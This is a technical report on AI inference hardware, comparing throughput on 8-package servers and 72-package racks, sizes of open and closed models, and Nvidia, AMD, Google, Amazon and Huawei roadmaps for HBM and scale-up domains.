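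Expert traffic can also slow generation. Zhao and colleagues estimate an upper limit of 67 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V3 when its experts communicate over InfiniBand, assuming that each GPU holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. The same calculation gives about 1,200 with the links of a GB200 rack. Neither figure includes the time to read long caches, and the second is purely theoretical. But the gap shows why a large scale-up domain is more valuable for generating attempts than for pretraining, where GPUs can do other work while data travels.

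Developers can shorten the wait by starting the next round before the slowest attempts have finished, or by training on attempts from a slightly older version of the model. The training data then no longer comes from the model being trained, which can make training unstable. Some mismatch exists even without these shortcuts, because the serving and training programs compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. In a mixture of experts, they may also send the same token to different experts. Developers can reduce this routing mismatch by recording the router's choices during generation and reusing them in training. Generating in FP4 while training in higher precision would probably widen the mismatch in probabilities, so the four-bit ceilings for serving may be harder to reach in reinforcement learning than with a finished model.

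## Evidence from serving benchmarks and released models

When serving the same large model, a chip in a 72-package rack usually produces 1.4 to 4 times as many tokens as a similar chip in an eight-package server, but this advantage disappears when users want very fast answers. The largest open model would fill about 63% of the memory of one new eight-package server, or about 7% of a rack's memory. Today's open models are therefore far below the size limits that racks impose. Developers keep the sizes of closed models secret, and outsiders can estimate them only roughly from prices and speeds.

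### What serving benchmarks measure

A serving benchmark runs one model on several systems and measures speed, the tokens per second each user receives, and throughput, the tokens per second the system produces per chip. An operator can trade one for the other by changing the batch size. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives an example from Nvidia's new Rubin rack. With 5 simultaneous requests, each received 161 tokens per second. With 1,536, each received 32, but total output was 61 times higher. Throughput figures are therefore comparable only at the same speed.

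The most detailed public results come from InferenceX, which SemiAnalysis runs continuously on more than 1,000 chips. In August 2026 it added AgentX, a test that replays recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes an initial set of 393 sessions. In the runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, and most of the input was already cached from earlier turns. AgentX counts both input and output tokens in its throughput figures, so they are much larger than those of tests with short prompts.

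InferenceX has so far compared only Nvidia and AMD chips. In October 2025, SemiAnalysis planned to add Google's and Amazon's chips within two months, but in August 2026 Quilici and colleagues still expected Google's to be added later that year. AMD's first rack was still to come, so every 72-package result is from Nvidia. The tests therefore compare only two domain sizes, 8 and 72 packages.

### The same chips in a server and in a rack

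Nvidia sells nearly identical Blackwell chips in two forms. The B200 and B300 go into servers with fast links between 8 packages, while the GB200 and GB300 go into racks with fast links between 72. Comparing the two forms on the same model nearly isolates the effect of the number of packages connected by fast links.

| Model | Tokens/s per user | 8-package server (tokens/s per chip) | 72-package rack (tokens/s per chip) | Rack's advantage |
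|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | 60 | B200 | GB200 | just under 3x |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | 130 | B200 | GB200 | almost none |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion | 90 | B300: 21,708 | GB300: 88,840 | 4.1x |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion | 96 | B200: 42,233 | GB300: 103,380 | 2.4x |
| GLM 5.3, 744 billion | 148 | B300: 9,932 | GB300: 16,193 | 1.6x |
| GLM 5.3, 744 billion | 205 | B300: 7,262 | GB300: 10,438 | 1.4x |
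| GLM 5.3, 744 billion | 262 | B300: 4,259 | GB300: 4,232 | none |

The results for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, come from *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026). The GLM figures come from SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B — B300 vs GB300 NVL72*, and the DeepSeek-V4-Pro figures come from similar SemiAnalysis pages. The GLM and DeepSeek-V4-Pro figures both use AgentX.

Patel and colleagues say the rack's advantage over the server shrinks at higher speeds because of batch size. Fast answers require small batches, and a small batch involves so little work that eight chips can handle it within their own links. Large batches use many experts at once, and spreading those experts over more chips helps only if the links are fast enough. On GLM 5.3 at 148 tokens per second, the rack served about 55 sessions at a time and the server about 14. At 262 tokens per second, each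 served about four.

The 4.1-fold advantage on DeepSeek-V4-Pro is probably too high. At 96 tokens per second, SemiAnalysis measured 42,233 tokens per second per chip on the B200 but only 19,653 on the newer B300, which has 50% more memory. The B300 software was evidently less well tuned. With equal tuning, a B300 should at least match a B200, so the rack's real advantage at this speed is probably no more than about 2.4x. The GB300's figures are also inconsistent, with higher throughput at 96 tokens per second than at 90. These probably come from different runs, because SemiAnalysis keeps updating the tests as the software improves.

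None of these results come close to the read-time ceiling. DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes up about 0.8 TB in FP4, which a B300 server can read in 12.5 ms. With speculative decoding at three tokens per pass, read time alone would allow 240 tokens per second, even on eight chips. The rack's advantage at 90 tokens per second therefore comes from serving more users at once. According to Quilici and colleagues, Nvidia's best GB300 configurations split decoding into groups of up to 32 chips and ran prefill on others, so no copy of the model used the whole domain.

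### What extra memory adds

GB200 and GB300 racks have the same number of packages and the same memory bandwidth, but the GB300 has 50% more HBM. SemiAnalysis found almost no difference in throughput on DeepSeek-V4-Pro when answers were generated at 111 tokens per second, with 30,098 tokens per second per chip on the GB200 and 30,421 on the GB300. With slower answers, the GB300 had up to 2.83 times the throughput of the GB200 in a test with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*. At 27 tokens per second, the GB300's cost per token was 2.31 times lower, although the hardware costs 20% more per hour.

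The weights partly explain how 50% more memory could bring a 2.83x gain. If every group of eight chips stores its own copy of the model, the 0.8 TB of weights takes the same space on both systems, and the room left for caches nearly doubles. The GB300's faster FP4 arithmetic probably contributes as well. AgentX shows a similar increase in cache space on servers, with room in HBM for the caches of about 22 million tokens on a B200 server and 43 million on a B300 server. HBM held 73% of the cached input that the B200 server needed with 196 simultaneous sessions, and 91% of what the B300 server needed with 384.

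Operators can also keep caches outside HBM. In a November 2026 test, the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on one B300 server with 512 active coding sessions. Nexithon Technologies reports that adding shared flash storage for the caches produced 3.7 times as many output tokens per GPU-hour. Without it, 60% of the prefill work went into recomputing text that the system had already processed. Both companies sell products that benefit from this result, but it suggests that a shortage of HBM for idle sessions does not have to limit model size.

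Nvidia's comparison of Rubin with the GB300 supports this. *More Performance From Every Byte* (Elmeleegy, 2026) reports that throughput per dollar on AgentX rose up to 30-fold, while HBM per package rose by only about 3%. The 30-fold figure is Nvidia's own best case. Nvidia reports the same gain in throughput per megawatt for DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 160 tokens per second, but the GB300's throughput has already fallen steeply at that speed, so the ratio would be smaller at lower speeds.

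### How the advantage changes with model size

If domains matter more for larger models, the rack's lead should grow with model size, and the AgentX results mostly fit that pattern. On MiniMax M3, which has 432 billion parameters, B200 and B300 servers beat the racks on throughput per dollar. The best configuration split the model over two B300 chips. Racks cost more per chip, and a model that fits on two chips gains little from a rack of 72. Quilici and colleagues also blame immature software. Nobody had yet tuned the programs that spread this model's experts across many chips, and the component that assigns requests to chips became a bottleneck.

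Kimi K3 has 1,488 GB of MXFP4 weights, slightly more than the 1,440 GB of memory in a B200 server, so operators have to spread it over several servers or use a pipeline. For months, vLLM, one of the main serving programs, could not combine a pipeline with speculative decoding, so the B200 performed very poorly on K3. The pipeline bound assumes that the two techniques work together, which is possible in theory but took time to implement.

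Nvidia reports that the GB300 rack has up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of an H200 server on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and up to 80 times on Kimi K3. The H200 server has 1.1 TB of HBM, which is enough for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's FP4 weights but not for K3's. The larger gap on K3 may partly reflect the model not fitting in the memory of one interconnect domain, but the comparison also changes the chip generation, and Quilici and colleagues note that neither Nvidia nor vLLM's developers had put much work into running K3 on the older chips.

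The penalty is also not universal. AMD's MI355X server has 50% more HBM than the B200 server and can hold K3. Running AMD's own serving software, it delivered more performance per dollar than a GB300 rack running vLLM when complete answers took 40 to 60 seconds.

### AA-AgentPerf

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a second test, AA-AgentPerf, which measures how many coding agents a system can support at once while still answering each one fast enough. The firm reports the main result as agents per megawatt of measured power. It gives participants 500 sample sessions for tuning and keeps the full test set private so that nobody can optimise for it, according to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*.

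Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that, in the first round, a GB300 rack supported 57.5 agents per chip and an H200 server supported 1.4. Per megawatt, they supported 61,400 and 2,600 agents. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of domain size, because the two systems also differ in chip generation, number formats and memory per chip.

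At a target of 20 tokens per second, Forkast gives 91,507 agents per megawatt for the GB300 rack and 3,551 for an eight-package MI355X server. Most of this 26-fold gap probably comes from software and differences between the chips rather than from the domain, even though the two systems have about the same amount of HBM per package. AMD did not submit the MI355X result, and Artificial Analysis built the configuration itself. The gap is also more than six times the largest one between Nvidia's own servers and racks in AgentX.

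### How much depends on software

Software can affect the results as much as the domain does. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, published by a venture capital firm, compares systems that have equal arithmetic speed but differ in one other respect. The gains range from 1.9x for more memory bandwidth to 19x for better software.

In November 2026, the startup doubleAI used its AI system Maxwell to tune DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for B200 chips. According to doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026), the tuned version had three times the peak throughput of vLLM on the same chips and beat every comparable published GB300 result. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and the model has a very small cache.

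SemiAnalysis verified that a serving program called TileRT reached up to 500 tokens per second on GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters in FP8, using a single B200 server for decoding. That is about three times as fast as a GB300 rack running ordinary software, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. The server would need 11.6 ms to read all the weights, which allows 86 passes per second, so each pass would have to yield almost six tokens to reach that speed. It's more likely that the chips read only the experts that the router had chosen, as Erdil's model predicts for very small batches.

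### The Inference Performance Index

Companies and forecasters often measure the supply of chips in FLOP/s, which ignores memory and interconnect. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces an alternative, Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index. The index is the modelled number of tokens each chip can produce on a fixed agentic workload, expressed in GB300 equivalents. Memory and interconnect affect a chip's score to the extent that they change its modelled throughput.

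By this measure, a GB300 is equivalent to about 25 H100s, although Nexithon Technologies reports that its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. A GB300 in a rack is equivalent to about 1.9 B300s in eight-package servers, even though the two products contain the same silicon. This estimate of the domain's effect is within the range SemiAnalysis measured.

Together, the two ratios imply that most of the gain since the H100 comes from something other than the larger domain. Dividing 25 by 1.9 leaves a 13-fold gain between two servers that each have eight packages. Arithmetic and bandwidth each rose by about 2.5x and memory capacity by 3.6x, so no single specification explains the 13-fold gain. Memory capacity can matter more than its 3.6x increase suggests, because caches have to fit in the memory left over after the weights. A trillion-parameter model in FP4 leaves 0.14 TB free on an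 H100 server and 1.7 TB on a B300 server, 12 times as much. Faster low-precision arithmetic probably also contributes to the gain.

Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combines the index with chip sales data and finds that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Average inference capacity per unit of compute therefore rose about 1.8-fold. If memory and links had been falling behind arithmetic, this ratio would have gone down.

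This growth is limited evidence about model size for two reasons. Part of it comes from replacing eight-package servers with racks, which operators can do only once. The index also holds the workload fixed, so it measures how cheaply the world can serve a given model, not how large a model it could serve. In a separate estimate for late 2025, Epoch AI based its calculations on a model similar to Kimi K2.6 and calibrated the results against InferenceX. It estimated that the chips it counted could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second, depending on context length.

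### The sizes of open models

Benchmarks measure the resources needed to run a model of a given size. The sizes developers choose are a different kind of evidence, because developers may build models much smaller than the hardware allows. If the eight-package server had limited their choices, the largest open models should cluster near its capacity.

DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 were released with FP8 weights, GLM 5.3 with FP8 and BF16 weights, and gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K3 with MXFP4 weights. The table counts every model at exactly four bits per parameter, whatever its release format, and compares the resulting size with the 2.2 TB of HBM in a B300 server. For the four models with a dash, SemiAnalysis lists only the total.

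| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights in FP4 | Share of a B300 server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 117 billion | 5 billion | 0.06 TB | 3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2026 | 397 billion | – | 0.20 TB | 9% |
| MiniMax M3 | 2026 | 432 billion | – | 0.22 TB | 10% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2026 | 550 billion | 55 billion | 0.28 TB | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 0.34 TB | 15% |
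| GLM 5.3 | 2026 | 744 billion | – | 0.37 TB | 17% |
| Muse Spark Open | 2026 | 816 billion | – | 0.41 TB | 18% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 0.52 TB | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 0.80 TB | 36% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 1.2 TB | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1.4 TB | 63% |

The eleven models do not cluster near the capacity of a server. The largest is 24 times the size of the smallest, and eight take up less than a quarter of a B300 server's memory. vLLM's developers found that DeepSeek-R1's weights fit on two B300 chips.

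The largest models come closer to fitting the hypothesis if each, in its published format, is compared with an eight-package server of its own time. DeepSeek-R1 took up 59% of an H200 server's memory when it came out in January 2025. Six months later, Kimi K2 took up 72% of a B200 server. Kimi K3, in July 2026, takes up 67% of a B300 server. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the exception, taking up only 36% of a B300 server in FP4. A developer who wants many companies to run its model has good reason to keep it within one server, since most of those companies don't own racks.

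But this growth fits a limit on compute as well as it fits a limit on memory, and a handful of record models is not enough to tell the two apart. Between R1 and K3, the largest model in the table grew 4.2-fold. The number of parameters that fit on a new eight-package server grew about 3.9-fold, from 1.1 trillion in FP8 on the H200 to 4.4 trillion in FP4 on the B300. Over the same period, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew by about 2.5x per year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which is also about 3.9-fold over 18 months.

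Kimi K3 is the most informative case. Moonshot released it even though it did not fit on the eight-package B200 servers that many operators already had, so that server size was not a hard limit for Moonshot. A GB300 rack can't have been the limit either, because K3 would fill only a small part of one.

### Inferring the size of closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their main models. Outsiders look for clues in prices, speeds and release histories.

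A model's serving speed gives an upper limit on its size. At 80 tokens per second, with three tokens per pass, the chips have 37.5 ms to read the weights. An H100 server can read about 1 TB in that time, so a model served this fast on H100s in 2024 could hardly have had more than a trillion parameters in FP8. This limit is almost useless for newer hardware. A GB300 rack can read its entire memory in 36 ms, so a speed of 80 tokens per second doesn't rule out any model that fits in the rack.

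A model's price can suggest both upper and lower limits on its size, because a model that needs more chips per token must cost more to serve, and competition should push the price down towards that cost. Open models can be used to calibrate these estimates. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so outsiders can see what a model of known size costs at a known speed. For example, Patel and colleagues list the providers of DeepSeek-R1 and find that a typical one delivers about 35 tokens per second per user. An analyst can then estimate how large a closed model would have to be to justify its price on similar hardware.

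Cost is an imperfect guide to a model's size because it depends on many other things. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* compares costs at three speeds. On a GB300 rack, a million tokens cost $0.009 at the slowest speed and $0.179 at the fastest, about 20 times as much. The rack served about 530 sessions at the slowest speed and about one at the fastest. Cost also varies with hardware at the same speed. Tokens from a B300 server cost four times as much as the rack's at the slowest speed but a third less at the fastest. At 50 tokens per second, SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* puts the cost of the same model 48% higher on AMD's MI355X than on the B200.

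An outsider sees only the price, which includes a profit margin of unknown size. A company short of chips may charge far more than its costs to keep demand down. A mixture of experts can add total parameters with little extra arithmetic, so price is better evidence of active parameters and cache size than of total parameters.

Release history helps interpret price and speed. When a company launches a new version at the same price and speed, outsiders often assume that it kept the same base model. A higher price and a lower speed suggest a larger one, especially if new hardware arrives at the same time. These guesses are plausible, but companies rarely confirm them. Quilici and colleagues put Kimi K3 in the same size range as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable 5, and use K3 as a stand-in for them in their tests, but they don't explain how they arrived at this. If they are right, the strongest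 closed models, like K3, take up only a small part of a rack.

### GPT-4.5

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it called its largest chat model so far. Using it through the API cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-4.5 as giant and expensive, and said the company had run out of the GPUs it needed to offer the model to more users. In April, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API in July.

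One explanation is that GPT-4.5 was too large for the domains available. Operators were then only beginning to receive GB200 racks, and most of the installed chips were in eight-package servers. OpenAI has not published the model's size, but a hypothetical model of 5 trillion parameters in FP8 shows how severe the problem could have been. With weights in half of the memory, it would need a pipeline of 16 H100 servers. One pass would take about 200 ms, so even with three tokens per pass each user would receive only 15 tokens per second. It would also use about eight times as much server time per token as a model that fits on one server. A GB200 rack could hold the same model and read its weights in 9 ms.

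This explanation fits Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion that operators were waiting for larger racks. If it is correct, very large models should return once those racks are common, and Kimi K3 and the estimates for Claude Mythos are consistent with that.

The other explanation is that GPT-4.5 was poor value on any hardware. In OpenAI's launch results, GPT-4.5 scored 37% on a competition mathematics test, while o3-mini, a far cheaper model trained to reason with reinforcement learning, scored 87%. When OpenAI announced the removal, it said that its new GPT-4.1 performed as well or better on many tasks at much lower cost and latency. GPT-4.1 cost $8 per million output tokens, about a nineteenth of GPT-4.5's price. At that point, using money and chips for reinforcement learning evidently achieved more than using them for a larger base model.

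GPT-4.5's high price may reflect a long and inefficient pipeline, or a decision to ration a product that competed for scarce chips with more useful ones. Poor value is the more likely reason for the withdrawal, because OpenAI did not bring GPT-4.5 back to the API when racks became common. It released GPT-5 in August 2025 at $10 per million output tokens. The shortage of large domains could still have made GPT-4.5 slower and more expensive than it would be today, but its history can't show that memory or links stopped OpenAI from building a larger model, because OpenAI trained it and sold access to it for several months on the hardware of the time.

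## Vendor hardware roadmaps and memory supply

In March 2025, Nvidia announced a rack for 2027 with about 150 TB of HBM, seven times as much as a GB300 rack. Reports since July 2026 suggest that Nvidia's largest domains in 2027 will instead be 72-package racks with 14 to 28 TB. HBM is scarce and getting more expensive, which raises the cost of serving large models but doesn't set a fixed limit on their size.

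### Shipped and announced systems

The table covers the main systems from five chip designers. HBM per domain is the number of packages times the rated HBM of each, so the figure for the GB300 rack is slightly higher than the 20 TB that software can use.

| System | Year | Packages per domain | HBM per package | HBM per domain | Bandwidth per package | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 server (Hopper) | 2022 | 8 | 80 GB | 0.64 TB | 3.3 TB/s | Shipped |
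| Nvidia H200 server (Hopper) | 2024 | 8 | 141 GB | 1.1 TB | 4.8 TB/s | Shipped |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 (Blackwell) | 2025 | 72 | 192 GB | 13.8 TB | 8 TB/s | Shipped |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 (Blackwell) | 2025 | 72 | 288 GB | 20.7 TB | 8 TB/s | Shipped |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 2026 | 72 | 288 GB | 20.7 TB | 22 TB/s | Shipments due from autumn 2026 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra NVL72 | 2027 | 72 | 192–384 GB | 14–28 TB | 23–33 TB/s | Memory undecided |
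| Nvidia Rubin Ultra NVL144 (Kyber) | 2027, reportedly 2028 | 144 | 1 TB as announced | 147 TB as announced | 32 TB/s as announced | Reportedly delayed and scaled down |
| Nvidia Feynman NVL1152 | 2028 or later | 1,152 | – | – | – | Planned |
| Google Ironwood pod (TPU v7) | 2025 | 9,216 | 192 GB | 1,770 TB | 7.4 TB/s | In service |
| Google TPU 8i pod | 2026 | 1,152 | 288 GB | 332 TB | 8.6 TB/s | Announced |
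| AMD MI355X server | 2025 | 8 | 288 GB | 2.3 TB | 8 TB/s | Shipped |
| AMD Helios (MI455X) | 2026 | 72 | 432 GB | 31 TB | 19.6 TB/s | Announced for late 2026 |
| Amazon Trainium2 UltraServer | 2024 | 64 | 96 GB | 6.1 TB | 2.9 TB/s | In service |
| Amazon Trainium3 UltraServer | 2025 | 144 | 144 GB | 20.7 TB | 4.9 TB/s | In service |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 2025 | 384 | 128 GB | 49 TB | 3.2 TB/s | Shipped |
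| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 2026 | 8,192 | 144 GB | 1,180 TB | 4 TB/s | Announced for late 2026 |

Google's pods are far larger than Nvidia's racks, but the chips in them are less closely connected. An Ironwood chip links directly to only six neighbours, with no switches like those in an NVL72 rack, so data for a distant chip has to pass through others. This especially slows traffic to and from the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. An Ironwood pod can hold a model hundreds of times the size of Kimi K3, but an operator serving a mixture-of-experts model has good reason to use only a small part of the pod for each copy.

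Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 fills 16 racks, connected by optical links. It holds more HBM than two GB300 racks, but each package has less than half the memory bandwidth of a GB300 package, and the system draws roughly four times as much power as a GB200 rack.

AMD's Helios has 432 GB of HBM per package, 50% more than Rubin, but slightly less bandwidth. Reading all of its memory therefore takes 22 ms, compared with 13 ms for Rubin. Wccftech's *Agentic AI Pushes CPUs to Pack 400 GB of Memory* gives the same capacity for this generation of AMD chips and an expected 288 GB for Google's TPU 8i.

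### Nvidia's changing names

The number in an Nvidia rack's name usually refers to packages, but for about a year it referred to compute dies. The GB200 NVL72 has 72 packages with two dies each. In March 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, switched to counting dies, starting with Rubin, so the first Rubin rack was named the NVL144. It also has 72 packages, and SemiAnalysis pointed out that its architecture is similar to the GB200 rack's.

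By March 2026 Nvidia had gone back to counting packages, so two of the names now mean something else.

| Name | Meaning in 2025 | Meaning in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVL72 | 72 packages | 72 packages |
| NVL144 | 72 packages with two dies each | 144 packages in one Kyber rack |
| NVL576 | 144 packages with four dies each | 576 packages in eight racks |

A 2025 forecast that mentions an NVL144 in 2026 therefore means a rack with 20.7 TB of HBM, not one with 147 TB.

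Memory totals can also mislead because they may include more than HBM. Nvidia's slides give both 365 TB and 150 TB for the original NVL576, according to public notes by Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer. The system's 144 packages have 1,024 GB of HBM each, or 147 TB in total, so the lower figure is the HBM. The higher one presumably includes memory attached to the CPUs, as does the "fast memory" figure that Nvidia lists for the GB300.

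### What determines HBM per package

A package's memory capacity is the number of stacks times the number of chips per stack times the capacity of each chip. A GB300 has 8 stacks of 12 chips with 3 GB each, which makes 288 GB. A GB200 also has 8 stacks but only 8 chips in each, which makes 192 GB.

Bandwidth depends on the number of stacks and on how many data pins each one has. It does not depend on how many chips are in the stack. Each stack delivers

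$$\frac{\text{pins} \times \text{speed per pin}}{8},$$

where the speed is in gigabits per second (Gb/s) and the division by eight converts bits to bytes. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data pins running at about 8 Gb/s, which gives about 1 TB per second. HBM4 doubles the number of pins to 2,048. In Rubin they run at 10.8 Gb/s, so eight stacks deliver 22 TB per second, or 2.75 times as much as in Blackwell, according to SemiAnalysis. The number and size of the memory chips are the same as in the GB300, so the capacity has not changed.

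Pin speed can vary with the memory that suppliers deliver. *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026), by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, gives a range of 8 to 11.7 Gb/s per pin for Rubin, or 16 to 24 TB per second per package. Ma and Patterson's figure of 1,638 GB per second for one HBM4 stack corresponds to 6.4 Gb/s per pin, well below what Nvidia now expects.

HBM4E, the next version, keeps the 2,048 pins but should run them at 14 to 16 Gb/s. Its memory chips hold 4 GB instead of 3 GB, so a 12-high stack holds 48 GB and a 16-high stack 64 GB. Customers can also modify the logic die at the bottom of the stack, which makes the design more complex.

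Taller memory stacks are harder to make. Every added chip needs thousands of vertical connections, and one bad connection can ruin the stack. Manufacturers also have to grind each chip thinner, because the top of the stack must be about level with the compute die for the cooling plate to sit flat. Heat from the lower chips also has further to travel.

Adding more stacks instead requires more die edge. The original Rubin Ultra design had 16 stacks around four compute dies, which makes a very large package. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra reportedly sticking to a dual-die design* cites a report from Taiwan's Commercial Times that packages of this size were warping, causing the compute dies to lose proper contact with the base underneath.

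### What determines the size of a domain

Copper links are cheap and reliable and use little power, but at NVLink speeds the signal fades after a metre or two. Nvidia therefore puts all 72 GPU packages and their switches into one rack, called Oberon, and connects them with more than 5,000 copper cables. GB200, GB300 and Rubin systems use this rack.

Kyber, the rack planned for Rubin Ultra, would fit 144 packages into the same copper reach. A cabled version would need more than 20,000 cables, and there would be no room for them, so compute trays would plug into one side of a rigid circuit board, the midplane, and switch trays into the other. Lockwood counted the connector pins on a 2025 prototype and got over 87,000 NVLink pins per rack. That prototype had 72 compute trays with two packages each, while the version Nvidia showed in March 2026 has 36 trays with four each.

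The midplane is very difficult to manufacture. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026), trade analyses describe a board of almost a square metre with 78 layers, made by laminating three 26-layer boards. Its copper traces are at most 25 micrometres apart. The impedance has to stay within 5% of its target along each trace, or the signal degrades.

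Optical links reach much further than copper, but the conventional modules that convert between electrical signals and light use a lot of power. Co-packaged optics saves power by moving the conversion next to the switch chip, which shortens the electrical path. Nobody yet makes switches with co-packaged optics for scale-up links in large numbers.

In Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands*, SemiAnalysis summarises Nvidia's approach as copper where possible and optics where necessary. As of March 2026, it expected these options:

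- Rubin: 72 packages per domain, connected with copper
- Rubin Ultra: 72 or 144 packages with copper, 288 by joining two Kyber racks with copper, and 576 by joining eight Oberon racks with co-packaged optics
- Feynman: 72 or 144 packages with copper, and 1,152 by joining eight Kyber racks with co-packaged optics

SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to build the 576-package system only in small numbers for testing, and warned that the plan for 1,152 packages was highly likely to change. Huang told financial analysts that the 1,152-package system would be "all CPO" (co-packaged optics), but Nvidia's technical blog described optics only between racks.

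### The Kyber delay

On 5 July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported several setbacks to these plans in a thread on X. It said that the 144-package Kyber rack had slipped by more than 12 months, to 2028, because of problems making the midplane, and that the 576-package system would probably be late or ship in low volume. It also said that Nvidia had cancelled two products. The first was the NVL72x2, a stopgap that would have joined two Oberon racks back to back with copper links, because large customers objected to its unusual shape and the work of operating it. The second was the version of Rubin Ultra with four compute dies, which left a two-die version with about half the performance.

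If this is right, Nvidia has no proven way to build a Rubin Ultra domain larger than 72 packages in 2027. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year*, Nvidia plans to make up the lost computing power by selling more Oberon racks. Those racks don't provide the larger domain.

Nvidia told Tom's Hardware on 6 July, "Our roadmap is intact," and did not answer follow-up questions. The reply does not rule out a Kyber delay, because Nvidia may already have changed the roadmap it was referring to. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reports that Nvidia denied the rumour and that suppliers in Taiwan expected little effect on its chip roadmap. A week later Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin systems but, as Shilov (2026) points out in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, did not address the reported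 Kyber delay. Vera Rubin uses the existing Oberon rack, so Huang's promise is not evidence for or against a Kyber delay.

The articles about the Kyber delay all trace back to the same SemiAnalysis thread, so they don't independently confirm it. Suppliers' share prices fell sharply, by up to 18% for one maker of circuit board materials, but this only shows that investors took the report seriously. Rubin Ultra's change from four dies to two is better supported, since the Commercial Times in Taiwan reported it separately. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU* adds that cooling four dies and 16 memory stacks would have been difficult and expensive.

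### Rubin Ultra's shrinking memory

In August, TrendForce reported that Nvidia had begun to consider three alternatives to the 12-high HBM4E planned for Rubin Ultra. The same month, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Nvidia was testing samples with 192 GB and 256 GB of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. Both figures match a package with eight stacks of eight memory chips each, using HBM4 for the smaller version and HBM4E for the larger. The table shows calculations for all four options, assuming eight stacks per package and TrendForce's pin speeds.

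| Memory | HBM per package | HBM per 72-package rack | Bandwidth per package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-high HBM4 | 192 GB | 14 TB | 23–25 TB/s |
| 12-high HBM4 | 288 GB | 21 TB | 23–25 TB/s |
| 8-high HBM4E | 256 GB | 18 TB | 29–33 TB/s |
| 12-high HBM4E | 384 GB | 28 TB | 29–33 TB/s |

With either 8-high HBM option, a Rubin Ultra rack in 2027 would hold less HBM than a GB300 rack from 2025. If weights took up half of the memory, the largest FP4 model the Rubin Ultra rack could hold would have 14 or 18 trillion parameters, depending on the option, compared with 20 trillion for the GB300 rack.

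Wang (2026) reported in September that Nvidia was reportedly moving Rubin Ultra towards eight-high HBM stacks as memory costs rose. Nvidia had not yet announced a final specification.

TrendForce gives two reasons for the change. A general shortage of DRAM, the memory chips stacked to make HBM, limits how much HBM manufacturers can make, and 12-high HBM4E may not be ready in time. TrendForce also says that Nvidia's main goal for Rubin Ultra is faster pins, and its second is shipping more GPUs. Shorter stacks help with the second goal because the memory chips in 100 packages with 12-high stacks are enough for 150 packages with 8-high stacks, as long as Nvidia can get enough compute dies and packaging for the extra 50. The 150 packages would have the same total capacity as the 100 and 50% more total bandwidth.

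Shorter HBM stacks reduce the maximum size of a model that has to fit in one rack. They hardly change the maximum for a model spread over a long pipeline, because each rack's memory also takes less time to read. For operators of such pipelines, the choice between HBM4 and HBM4E matters more than stack height.

### How far to trust a roadmap

Nvidia presented Rubin and Rubin Ultra in March 2025. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Rubin, Rubin Ultra, Next-Gen Vera CPUs Next Year* recorded the plans, which can be compared with the situation 18 months later.

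| | Plan in March 2025 | Situation in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin rack | 72 packages, second half of 2026 | 72 packages, shipments from autumn 2026 |
| Rubin bandwidth per package | 13 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| Rubin Ultra package | Four dies, 1 TB of HBM | Two dies, less than 400 GB (reported) |
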